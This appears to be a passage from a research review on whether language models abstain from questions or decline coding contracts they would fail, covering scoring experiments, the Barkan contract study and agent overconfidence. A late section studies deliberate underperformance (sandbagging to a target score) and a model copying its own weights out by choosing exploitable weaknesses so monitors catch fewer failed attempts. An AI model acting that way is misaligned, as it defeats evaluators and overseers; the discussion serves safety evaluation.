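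The same models did much worse when they had to answer GPQA questions under the same stakes. The table shows how often they refused.

| Points for a correct and a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 8 and −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 4 and −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 1 and −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
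| 1 and −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 0 and −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% |

Claude refused clearly more often as the stakes rose, while the other two models' refusals hardly changed. In the last row, a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so even a model that was certain of every answer had no reason to give one. GPT-4o still answered 93% of the questions, which overconfidence does not explain well. The models also refused a few questions at the mildest stakes, where even random guessing would have gained points.

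Wu and colleagues found that models could calculate expected values but rarely did so when answering science questions. Of the 100 replies to GPQA questions they read, only four included the calculation, all correctly, compared with 95 of 100 replies in the box game. In a typical reply to a science question, the model judged the stakes without calculating. One model put its confidence at 95%, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, and reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, even though answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average.

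This suggested splitting the task. Wu and colleagues tried a single prompt that asked for an answer, then a confidence, then a decision on whether to submit. They also tried three separate prompts, in which the model answered the question without seeing the stakes, rated its confidence in the answer, and then decided whether to submit, given the answer, the confidence and the stakes. The table gives average scores for six models (the three above and a smaller model from each developer) when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions from 57 subjects.

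| Prompt | MMLU | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes and no option to refuse | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
| Stakes stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Stakes stated, three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | +0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Stating the stakes helped a little, and listing the steps in one prompt gave no consistent further improvement. Putting the same steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, so the gain came from having the model decide separately whether to answer or abstain, after it had worked through the question. Separate prompts also helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before replying. On GPQA, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 with the stakes stated to −0.52 with separate prompts, and R1's rose from −1.41 to −0.23.

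A useful policy must score higher than both answering everything and refusing everything, which scores 0. With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored +0.33 on MMLU. Answering everything would have scored −0.12, so the model must have refused many of the questions it would have got wrong. On GPQA its score rose from −3.21 to −0.05, but refusing every question would have scored slightly higher. GPT-4o was also cautious only when the penalty for errors justified it. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, separate prompts left its GPQA score unchanged at 0.44. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.32 to 0.14 under the same scoring, because it refused questions on which even a guess would have gained points on average. Part of the smaller model's improvement at high stakes therefore came from general caution.

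### Paying for "I don't know"

The experiments described above gave no points for abstaining, but *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards it. Its prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes the break-even confidence 70%. The prompt also asks for a numerical confidence and opens with five norms, including to tell the truth and to assume nothing without evidence. If the model answers "I don't know", it must still give its best guess, so the researchers can check whether it would have been right.

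They tested the prompt mainly on GPT-5 mini, using 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, many of them about obscure people and things. (Their appendix lists the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, which may be a mistake.) They removed the prompt's components one at a time to see what each did. The last column is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. It is 0 if the model abstains at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer and no right ones.

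| Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among the answers given | Targeting of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the request for a confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the norms | 69% | 42% | 0.38 |

The points and the norms both made the model abstain more, while asking for a numerical confidence made it abstain less. Without that request, the model declined three-quarters of the questions, including many that it would have answered correctly. Stating its confidence in each answer apparently helped the model choose which questions to answer.

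The norms leave the points unchanged, so they should not affect a model that only maximizes its score. Yet they cut the share of questions answered by about 13 percentage points, which looks like compliance. The model's own information about its answers also helped determine which extra questions it declined. Without the norms, 42% of its answers were wrong, so if it had chosen the extra abstentions at random, about 42% of them would have fallen on questions it would have got wrong. The reported rates imply that about two in three did.

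The size of the stakes mattered much less than their presence. Zong and colleagues varied the points but left out the norms, while still asking the model for its confidence. GPT-5 mini's abstention rates did not follow the break-even confidence at all closely.

| Points for a wrong answer | Points for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not mentioned | 0% | 12% |
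| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 26% |
| −1 | not mentioned | 50% | 15% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 31% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 35% |
| −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 31% |

With a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.2 for "I don't know" doubled abstention, from 15% to 31%. Quadrupling that reward raised the break-even point by another 30 percentage points but raised abstention by only four. Raising the penalty to 100 had no visible effect. In the most extreme case, "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, so the model should never have answered. It still gave 68% of its correct answers and 22% of its incorrect ones.

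Even with the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini earned fewer points than the 5,707 it would have earned by replying "I don't know" to all 14,267 questions. It earned about 4,823 with the full prompt and 3,383 without the norms. With the full prompt, 64% of its answers were correct, but accuracy had to exceed 70% for answering to earn more than abstaining. The prompt made the model better at choosing which questions to decline, but the model still answered too often for the stakes it had been given.

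A simpler method did at least as well for this model. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence in each answer, without mentioning points or norms, then ranked the answers by confidence and kept the top 56%. This gave a targeting score of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for I-CALM. I-CALM did better on the two other models in this comparison, by a small margin on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and a large one on Llama-3-8B (0.49 against 0.28). For Gemini, adding the reward for "I don't know" reduced the share of questions answered by only one percentage point, while adding the norms reduced it by 13.

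### Why some studies find movement and others almost none

The table sets the main results side by side, with the change in break-even confidence that each experiment made.

| Study | Model and questions | Break-even confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 models, MedQA | 0% to 99% | 0% throughout |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPQA | 0% to 99% | 5% to 21% |
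| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPQA | 0% to 89% | 1% to 6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | 0% to 89% | 2% to 22% |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 50% to 60%, by adding a reward for "I don't know" | 15% to 31% |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 70% to 99.4%, by raising the penalty | 31% throughout |

Much of the conflict between studies arises because they changed different things. Introducing a reward for abstention can make a model abstain much more often, while increasing an existing penalty usually has little effect. RiskEval found no response in GPT-5 mini, while I-CALM found a large one in the same model. But when I-CALM changed only the size of the penalty, as RiskEval did, it also found no response.

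The way a prompt offers abstention can affect abstention more than any number in the prompt. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini declined 71% of the questions and Llama-3-8B declined nearly all of them when instructed to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, with no points and no request for a confidence. Moon measured the same effect in the 12 small models. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

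Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. In the worst case, Moon found that a model declined 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, which a consistent decision-maker would not do. A study that compared only one prompt with the line and one without it could have reported a large rise in caution even though the models hardly used the threshold.

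Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast in newer models. They deleted the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so abstaining was the only way to avoid a penalty. They then looked at questions each model had reliably solved before the deletion. GPT-5-mini chose one of the remaining options on about 13% of them, whether the penalty for an error was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Telling models to abstain if no option was valid had a much larger effect. Compared with a prompt that only stated the scores, this instruction cut wrong choices from 31% to 9% for Gemini-3.0-Flash and from 76% to 46% for GPT-4.1-nano.

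The flat response to the penalties in this experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. A correct answer earned 4 points, so even the largest penalty put the break-even confidence at only 33%. A model that wrongly thought one of the options was probably right should have chosen it at all three penalties. It was also reasonable for models to respond to the instruction, because it contained the useful information that there might be no right answer.

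Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between questions and between models. GPT-4o abstained on a fifth of GPQA at the highest penalty and on none of MedQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to stakes that barely affected GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions. The studies also differ in how large a change they look for. A rise in abstention from 2% to 22% is clear evidence that stakes matter, but it is far smaller than the rise expected from a model that maximizes its score. Moon recounts a similar result from a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues. Four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that always abstains.

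Few of these results concern recent large models. The experiments that vary the penalty mostly cover small models or models from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is among the newest. Kim and Jung tested the larger Claude Sonnet 5, which chose an invalid option on 19% of the questions it had reliably solved, but they used only one penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty affects its answers.

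## Work-contract experiments: do models turn down coding tasks they would fail?

In most of the question-answering experiments, a model never learned whether its earlier answers were right. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model got nine offers of paid work in a row and learned the result of every contract it accepted. The experiment therefore tested whether a model that kept losing money would start to turn down contracts, and whether it would turn down the ones it would fail.

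The contracts come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python problems. Each problem describes a function, and the model has to write it. Barkan and colleagues kept only the 271 tasks that every model in the study solved and the 193 that every model failed. They then listed every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. There are 2⁹ = 512 such orders, and each became one trial, with the tasks drawn at random from the two pools. (They swapped out some tasks for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after they had built the set.)

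At every position, 256 of the 512 contracts are solvable, so a model breaks even on average whether it accepts everything or declines everything. Earlier results don't help predict the next task either, because any run of eight tasks is followed by a solvable ninth task in one trial and an unsolvable one in another.

### One trial from start to finish

The opening instructions include the $1 stakes, the warning to decline doubtful contracts, and a direction to take particular note of contracts the model accepted and failed, since these show that "you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future!"

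The model then sees a task and replies with one line giving its estimated likelihood of success and a YES or NO. If it accepts, it writes the code and is told the result. If it declines, it is not told whether it would have succeeded. Before the next offer, a message gives its total profit and reminds it to reflect on its record. All of this stays in the conversation.

An invented trial might go like this:

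| Contract | Could the model solve it? | Stated likelihood | Decision | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | Accept | $1 |
| 2 | No | 92% | Accept | $0 |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | Accept | $1 |
| 4 | No | 90% | Accept | $0 |
| 5 | No | 85% | Accept | −$1 |
| 6 | Yes | 88% | Accept | $0 |
| 7 | No | 75% | Decline | $0 |
| 8 | Yes | 78% | Decline | $0 |
| 9 | Yes | 90% | Accept | $1 |

This model finishes with $1, the same as if it had accepted all nine contracts, because declining contract 7 saved a dollar and declining contract 8 cost one. With perfect foresight it would have made $5. The model also finds out whenever it was wrong to accept a contract, but never when it was wrong to decline one.

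### From the first contract to the ninth

Barkan and colleagues measured each model's behaviour at each of the nine positions, averaged over the 512 trials. The table shows the change from the first contract to the ninth.

| Model | Discrimination (AUROC) | Average stated likelihood | Acceptance rate | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Slightly better | Almost unchanged, well above 50% | Almost unchanged | Stays near $0 |
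| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No better | Somewhat lower, still well above 50% | Falls to about 50% by contract 5 | Rises |
| Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 | Slightly better at most | Still above 50% | Falls | Rises a great deal |
| A model with perfect foresight | 1 | 50% | 50% | $0.50 |

More capable models tended to learn more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. As the trial went on, several smaller models got worse at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

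No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and GPT 4.1's estimates hardly moved, even though the evidence against them built up quickly. A model that accepts its first eight contracts fails four of them on average. If its chance of success were 90% on each task, it would fail four or more out of eight only about once in 200 trials. Some optimism would still be reasonable after so few tasks. After four successes and four failures, a model that gave its initial estimate of 90% as much weight as ten earlier tasks would put its chance of success at 13 in 18, or 72%.

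*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when feedback was sometimes incomplete or wrong. Models could accurately report performance figures researchers gave them, but they struggled to assess themselves reliably from experience. In the contract experiment, the model is given its total profit but not its success rate, so it has to work out from the conversation how often it has failed.

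### Why rising profit means selective refusal

Tossing a coin would also give a 50% acceptance rate, so Sonnet 3.5's fall to that rate is not a success in itself. The profits are more informative, because the even split of tasks makes them easy to interpret.

Let H and F again be the shares of solvable and unsolvable tasks that a model accepts. Half of the contracts are solvable, and the model earns $1 on a share H of them. The other half are unsolvable, and it loses $1 on a share F of them. Its expected profit per contract is therefore

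½H − ½F = ½(H − F).

If a model refuses at random, H and F fall together and the profit stays at zero. The same happens if it refuses whenever it has just failed, or refuses more and more often as the trial goes on, because what happened earlier in the trial is unrelated to whether the next task is solvable. A model can earn a profit only by accepting solvable tasks more often than unsolvable ones, and its profit can rise only if that gap widens. So when Sonnet 3.5's profit rose, it must have been declining mostly tasks that it would have failed.

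This is compatible with its flat AUROC, because AUROC measures how well a model's estimates order the tasks across all thresholds, while profit depends on the one threshold the model uses. A model that accepts nearly everything hardly uses that ordering. The table below shows this for an imaginary model whose AUROC stays at 0.65, assuming its confidence in each kind of task follows a bell curve.

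| Acceptance rate | Solvable tasks accepted (H) | Unsolvable tasks accepted (F) | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| 95% | 97.6% | 92.4% | $0.03 |
| 80% | 87.4% | 72.6% | $0.07 |
| 50% | 60.7% | 39.3% | $0.11 |
| 20% | 27.4% | 12.6% | $0.07 |

This model's profit roughly quadruples when its acceptance rate falls from 95% to 50%, although it gets no better at telling tasks it can do from tasks it would fail. Barkan and colleagues attribute the real models' gains mainly to lower acceptance rates rather than to better discrimination. That correctly describes what changed during the trial, but accepting fewer tasks raised profit only because the models could already tell the tasks apart to some degree.

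The instruction to be "more judicious" may well explain why the models became more cautious, but not which contracts they declined, because it was the same for every task. As with the norms in I-CALM, the results may reflect both compliance and self-knowledge.

The choice of tasks limits what the profits can show about self-knowledge. Every contract used a task that either all the models could solve or none could. Barkan and colleagues left out the other 676 tasks, 59% of the benchmark, on which some models succeeded and others failed. A model could therefore profit just by recognizing tasks that are hard for language models in general, so the experiment cannot show whether Sonnet 3.5 knew how its own abilities differed from those of other models. Testing that would require contracts based on the omitted tasks.

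*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these kinds of foresight in another setting, using an agent trained to predict its own results. The agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

### Why acceptance fell further than stated confidence

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate dropped sharply while its stated likelihoods of success fell only a little. This can happen if a model has a high threshold for accepting contracts and most of its estimates lie just above that threshold. Suppose a model accepts only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of success, and its estimate for most tasks is 85%. If a few failures lower its estimates by ten points, it will decline most of the contracts it would previously have accepted, even though it still estimates a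 75% chance of success.

To look for such thresholds in the models' decisions, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, w, which could range from −$8 to $8. Within each group, they found the threshold on stated likelihood that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions for every model.

They then used the thresholds to estimate how much each model valued money. Economists describe this with a utility function, u(w), which gives the value of having w dollars. A model whose estimate is exactly at its threshold, p, should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

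p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives all the other values one at a time. If the threshold at w = 0 is 80%, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −4, which means that losing the first dollar counts four times as much as gaining the first dollar.

In this fit, every model was risk averse at every level of profit. Most models' risk aversion was roughly constant but dropped after losses of more than $2. This loosely resembles prospect theory, an account of human choice in which people take more risks after losing money. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. For example, if a model estimates a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 50%, accepting a $1 contract is a sensible decision based on a bad estimate.

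The evidence for rationality is thinner than it looks. One of the two tests was whether each utility function rises with wealth, as it should for anyone who prefers more money to less. But the equation can be rearranged to

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p)/p,

and the right-hand side is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%. Every fitted function therefore has to rise, whatever the model does. The other test, whether decisions follow a threshold, is a real one, but it is easy to pass for a model that accepts almost everything. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero already classifies 95% of its decisions correctly. The result means more for models that declined often, such as Sonnet 3.5. Even there, the model writes its likelihood just before its decision, on the same line, which may encourage it to make the two agree.

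"Risk aversion" may also be the wrong name for a high threshold. If a model's threshold were 80% at every level of profit, each further dollar would be worth only a quarter of the one before it, and the eighth dollar would be worth 1/16,384 of the first. It is hard to believe that a model values money this way. A simpler explanation is that the model's stated estimates are too high and its decisions allow for this. If it succeeds at only half the tasks it rates at 80%, it should set its threshold at 80% even if it is risk-neutral. The fit cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the stated likelihoods are the model's real beliefs.

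The fit also doesn't show whether the thresholds rose during a trial. A balance of $0 can occur on the first contract or after four successes and four failures, and the fit groups these cases together. In the December 2025 paper, Barkan and colleagues attribute the fall in acceptance to a modest drop in overconfidence combined with existing risk aversion. The abstract of an earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead states that the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved "by increasing their risk aversion". Both explanations are consistent with a model that states only slightly lower likelihoods of success but accepts far fewer contracts. Comparing thresholds at the same balance early and late in the trial would help decide between them.

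The contract experiment found near-rational decisions, whereas models in RiskEval often answered against their own stated confidence. The results may differ because RiskEval varied the penalty and the contract experiment used only one. The contract experiment can therefore show that a model has a threshold, but not whether that threshold would change if failure cost $10. A model with a fixed threshold of 80% could look rational in the contract experiment and badly wrong in RiskEval.

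### An earlier version in which a formula made the decisions

Five months before the paper, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied contracts without letting the models choose, in an AI Alignment Forum post titled *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* They asked each model how likely it was to succeed on BigCodeBench tasks, then calculated which contracts it would accept under a given threshold. The result therefore depended only on the quality of the models' estimates, not on their attitudes to risk. The contracts did not form a sequence, and the models received no feedback.

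If a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1, a model breaks even by solving 50% of the tasks it accepts. Under these terms, with half the tasks solvable, GPT-4.1 would have accepted every contract, failed half of them and earned nothing overall. The models generally did no better than chance. Llama-3-70b, the least capable model in the group, made the highest profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

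Barkan and colleagues then chose the threshold that would have earned each model the most, given its actual results. For GPT-4.1 this was 97%, with a profit of about $0.10 per contract, a fifth of what perfect foresight would earn. The profit formula implies that at this threshold GPT-4.1 would have accepted solvable tasks about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones. Its estimates could therefore help separate the two, but only at the top of the scale.

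Risk aversion fitted to a model's choices can be misleading when the model's estimates are inflated. If GPT-4.1 were risk-neutral and knew how inflated its estimates were, it would decline every task it gave less than a 97% chance of success. Anyone who took those estimates at face value would conclude that it counted losses about 32 times as heavily as gains.

In the post, the researchers corrected the threshold by hand, using results the model would not normally have. In the paper, Sonnet 3.5 made a similar correction itself after a few contracts. GPT 4.1 did not, although it also had something to gain from doing so.

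Even with the best threshold, the models in the post beat chance only when a middling share of the tasks was solvable. If f is the solvable share, accepting a group of contracts pays only when

H/F > (1 − f)/f.

When only a tenth of tasks are solvable, a model has to accept solvable tasks more than nine times as readily as unsolvable ones to make a profit, and declining everything is usually safer. When nine-tenths are solvable, accepting everything earns $0.80 per contract, and a refusal helps only if the model is quite sure to fail. The main experiment's even split is therefore close to the best case for showing that a model's choices have value. The same model might not benefit from choosing its work in a job where most tasks are easy or most are impossible.

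### Predictions before and during the work

The paper's other two experiments measured confidence without letting models decline tasks. In one, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and had them attempt the tasks separately. In the prompt, they warned the models that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake", but every model was still overconfident. Most models could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to make this distinction better, though most Claude models still did so less well than several of the Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

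No people took the test, so these predictions are hard to judge in absolute terms. In the forum post, Barkan and colleagues say the benchmark's easy and hard problems may simply look alike. The paper cites work by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, where models discriminated as well as people or better, with AUROC scores similar to those on the coding tasks.

The remaining experiment used longer tasks, where a model can't work out the full solution before predicting whether it will succeed. Ten models tried to fix software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each (such as running a command or editing a file). After every call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully.

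Only GPT 4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident as it learned more about the problem, though the researchers had expected the models' estimates to improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail, but it then rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

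Newer coding agents have the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model made the in-advance estimate, and it could read the code but not run or change it. Another copy made the after-the-fact estimate by reviewing the finished work. The last column shows what each agent would have earned on average from a $1 contract on every task.

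| Agent | Tasks solved | After-the-fact estimate | In-advance AUROC | After-the-fact AUROC | Profit per task if it accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | −$0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | −$0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | −$0.56 |

Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, so an agent that followed them would have accepted almost every contract. For all three agents, the advance estimates separated solvable from unsolvable tasks slightly better than the reviews did, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution can distract a reviewer from how hard the task was.

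They also asked for estimates partway through the work. Claude's in-advance estimates had been the most informative of the three models'. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on successful and unsuccessful attempts, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence fell like this would have abandoned successful attempts as well as failing ones, and such blanket caution earns nothing in the contract experiment.

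When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for successful solutions and 16 for failed ones. This pattern is more useful, though it could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

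### What the contract experiment leaves untested

The experiment has no version without money, so it doesn't measure the effect of the financial framing. The $1 stakes are the same in every contract, so the change between the first and ninth contracts measures the combined effect of feedback and the repeated reminders to learn from it. Sonnet 3.5 might have become just as selective if the messages had reported only "correct" or "incorrect".

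Barkan and colleagues used the same instructions in every trial, so the effects of feedback and advice are also mixed together. A model that fails a contract gets evidence about its ability, but it has already read advice on how to interpret that evidence. Rerunning the trials without the line about overconfidence would show whether models become more careful without being advised to. Another version could keep the advice but withhold the results. If acceptance still fell, feedback about failures would not be the cause.

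Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the models had to work without hidden reasoning, which is not how people usually use reasoning models. With reasoning, a model might estimate its chances better or calculate the value of accepting, which models rarely did unprompted in the question-answering experiments. Reasoning did not improve confidence estimates in the bug-fixing experiment, but that experiment offered no contracts to decline. They suggest repeating the contract experiment with longer tasks, so that models could reason without solving the task first.

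The newest models in the experiment, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Results from Kaddour and colleagues suggest that slightly later agents were also overconfident, but those agents did not decide whether to accept work.

The stated likelihoods may also not be faithful, meaning that a model's decisions might rest on something other than the confidence it reports. Barkan and colleagues raised this possibility in the limitations section of *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* and wrote that the forthcoming paper would contain some evidence of it. In that paper, they argue that the close match between likelihoods and decisions supports the reported figures. This doubt doesn't affect the profits, which come from the decisions alone.

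### Why this matters for misuse and misalignment

A model that declines what it cannot do is more useful to an honest user, but the same ability would also help a model that is doing harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is more dangerous than one that tries everything. The same applies to a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, trying to gain resources or evade oversight.

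In the forum post, Barkan and colleagues worked through two such cases with data from the coding tasks. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability, for example to stay under a regulatory limit. To hit a target score, the model needs an accurate estimate of how many questions it would get right if it tried. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of solving each question, its true chance is 50%, and it is aiming for a score of 40%. It will try 40/90 of the questions, or 44%, and deliberately fail the rest. But it will solve only half of those it tries, so it will score 22%.

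Barkan and colleagues calculated what real models would score if they used their stated likelihoods in this way. All of them would fall far short of their targets. Claude Opus 4, aiming for GPT-4.1's score, would do worse than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama Scout, which an evaluator would probably notice. No model tried to sandbag in this exercise, and the shortfall disappears when every question is within a model's ability. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators include very hard questions in their tests. A person with data on the model's true success rates could correct its estimates, so sandbagging with human help might be much harder to detect.

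The other case is a model that tries to copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. It comes across a long series of possible security weaknesses, can exploit only a few of them, and risks being shut down each time it tries and fails. If f is the share it can exploit and c is the share of failed attempts that the monitors catch, its chance of eventually escaping is

1 / [1 + c × (1 − f)F / (fH)],

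where H and F are now the shares of exploitable and unexploitable weaknesses that it attempts. Barkan and colleagues set the chance for a model that picks at random at 5%. To double that to 10%, a model has to attempt exploitable weaknesses only about 2.1 times as readily as the others. With coding tasks standing in for security weaknesses, many of the models roughly doubled their chance.

Overconfidence is less of an obstacle here than in sandbagging. A model that can wait indefinitely needs to act only on its most confident predictions, and it can succeed on those tasks more often than average even if all its estimates are too high. The figures are very rough, though, because most models gave their highest likelihood of success to only 50 to 100 tasks. For three models, the sample was so small that the estimated chance of escape came out at 100%. Writing a correct Python function is also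 quite different from writing malicious code that monitors fail to notice.

Barkan and colleagues judge that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several of these scenarios, but they warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly. The contract results support this warning, because Sonnet 3.5 made better decisions after only a few results, with no additional training and little change in its ability to distinguish tasks it could do from tasks it would fail. A test of self-knowledge that gives no feedback could therefore underestimate how well a model would choose its actions after a few failures. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring models' confidence before they attempt a task directly on control evaluations, in which models try to get harmful code past a monitor.

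## Wording experiments: does talk of money or bets change behaviour by itself?

The contract experiment did not isolate the effect of talking about money. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. It presented the same decision to nine models as a rule about probability, as a choice between two errors that each carry a penalty, and as a bet. All three versions have the same best answer for a risk-neutral decision-maker, so a model whose choice changes between versions is reacting to the wording.

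### One decision in three wordings

The decisions came from three domains, each with 500 cases. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's details and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and decided whether to vote a player out. In the scientific cases, it read about a survey experiment with two conditions and made decisions that depended on which condition would produce the higher average.

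In one example, a patient should get screening if the chance of disease is at least 20%. The first version of the prompt states that threshold. The second states that missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one. The third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, while declining the bet scores 0.

If a bet gains r points or loses 1, the penalty λ is 1/r. By the break-even formula, a bet with probability p of winning is worth accepting when

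p > 1/(r + 1).

The error penalties give the same threshold, because the expected penalty is pr for not screening and 1 − p for screening. Smolin and Wilder used four values of r.

| Gain from a winning bet (r) | Threshold | Equivalent penalty (λ) | Threshold for the bet if losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.11 | 18.2% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.05 | 9.5% |

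The last column applies only to the bet. In the error-cost version, both mistakes are losses, so doubling the weight of every loss does not change the threshold. A loss-averse model should therefore be more cautious in the bet version than in the other two.

### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

To compare thresholds, the researchers needed to know how likely the model thought the disease was. They gave it 16 prompts for each case. Twelve covered the three versions at each of the four values of r, and one asked for a decision with no stakes. The other three asked for the likelihood, one as a number, one as a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges.

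Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They call it a latent belief, but it has to do only one thing, which is to predict what the model will answer. The probabilities that the model states should scatter around z. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model chooses "yes" should rise with z according to

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

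where the log-odds of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The researchers estimate α and β separately for each prompt. A larger β means a sharper switch from "no" to "yes". The model's threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to choose either, and there the log-odds of z equals −α/β.

Suppose that β is 2 for a prompt with a stated threshold of 20%, and α is 2.77. Then −α/β is −1.39, which corresponds to a z of 20%, so the model follows the instruction exactly. If α is 1.69 for the matching bet, the threshold is 30%. For a patient with a z of 30%, this model would recommend screening about 75% of the time but accept the bet only half the time.

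The researchers fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. They estimated z from a model's answers to the likelihood questions and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no visible difference. For the best models, the answer to the plain probability question alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so their stated probabilities predicted their decisions well.

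### Bets made weaker models more cautious

The study reports fitted thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google; Qwen3 32B, a larger open model; and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the three. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones, and the wording made little difference to them. The two weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and these models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

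Inflated estimates can't explain that gap, though they may explain the high thresholds in the contract experiment. All three versions of a decision are based on the same z, so inflated estimates would raise all three thresholds together.

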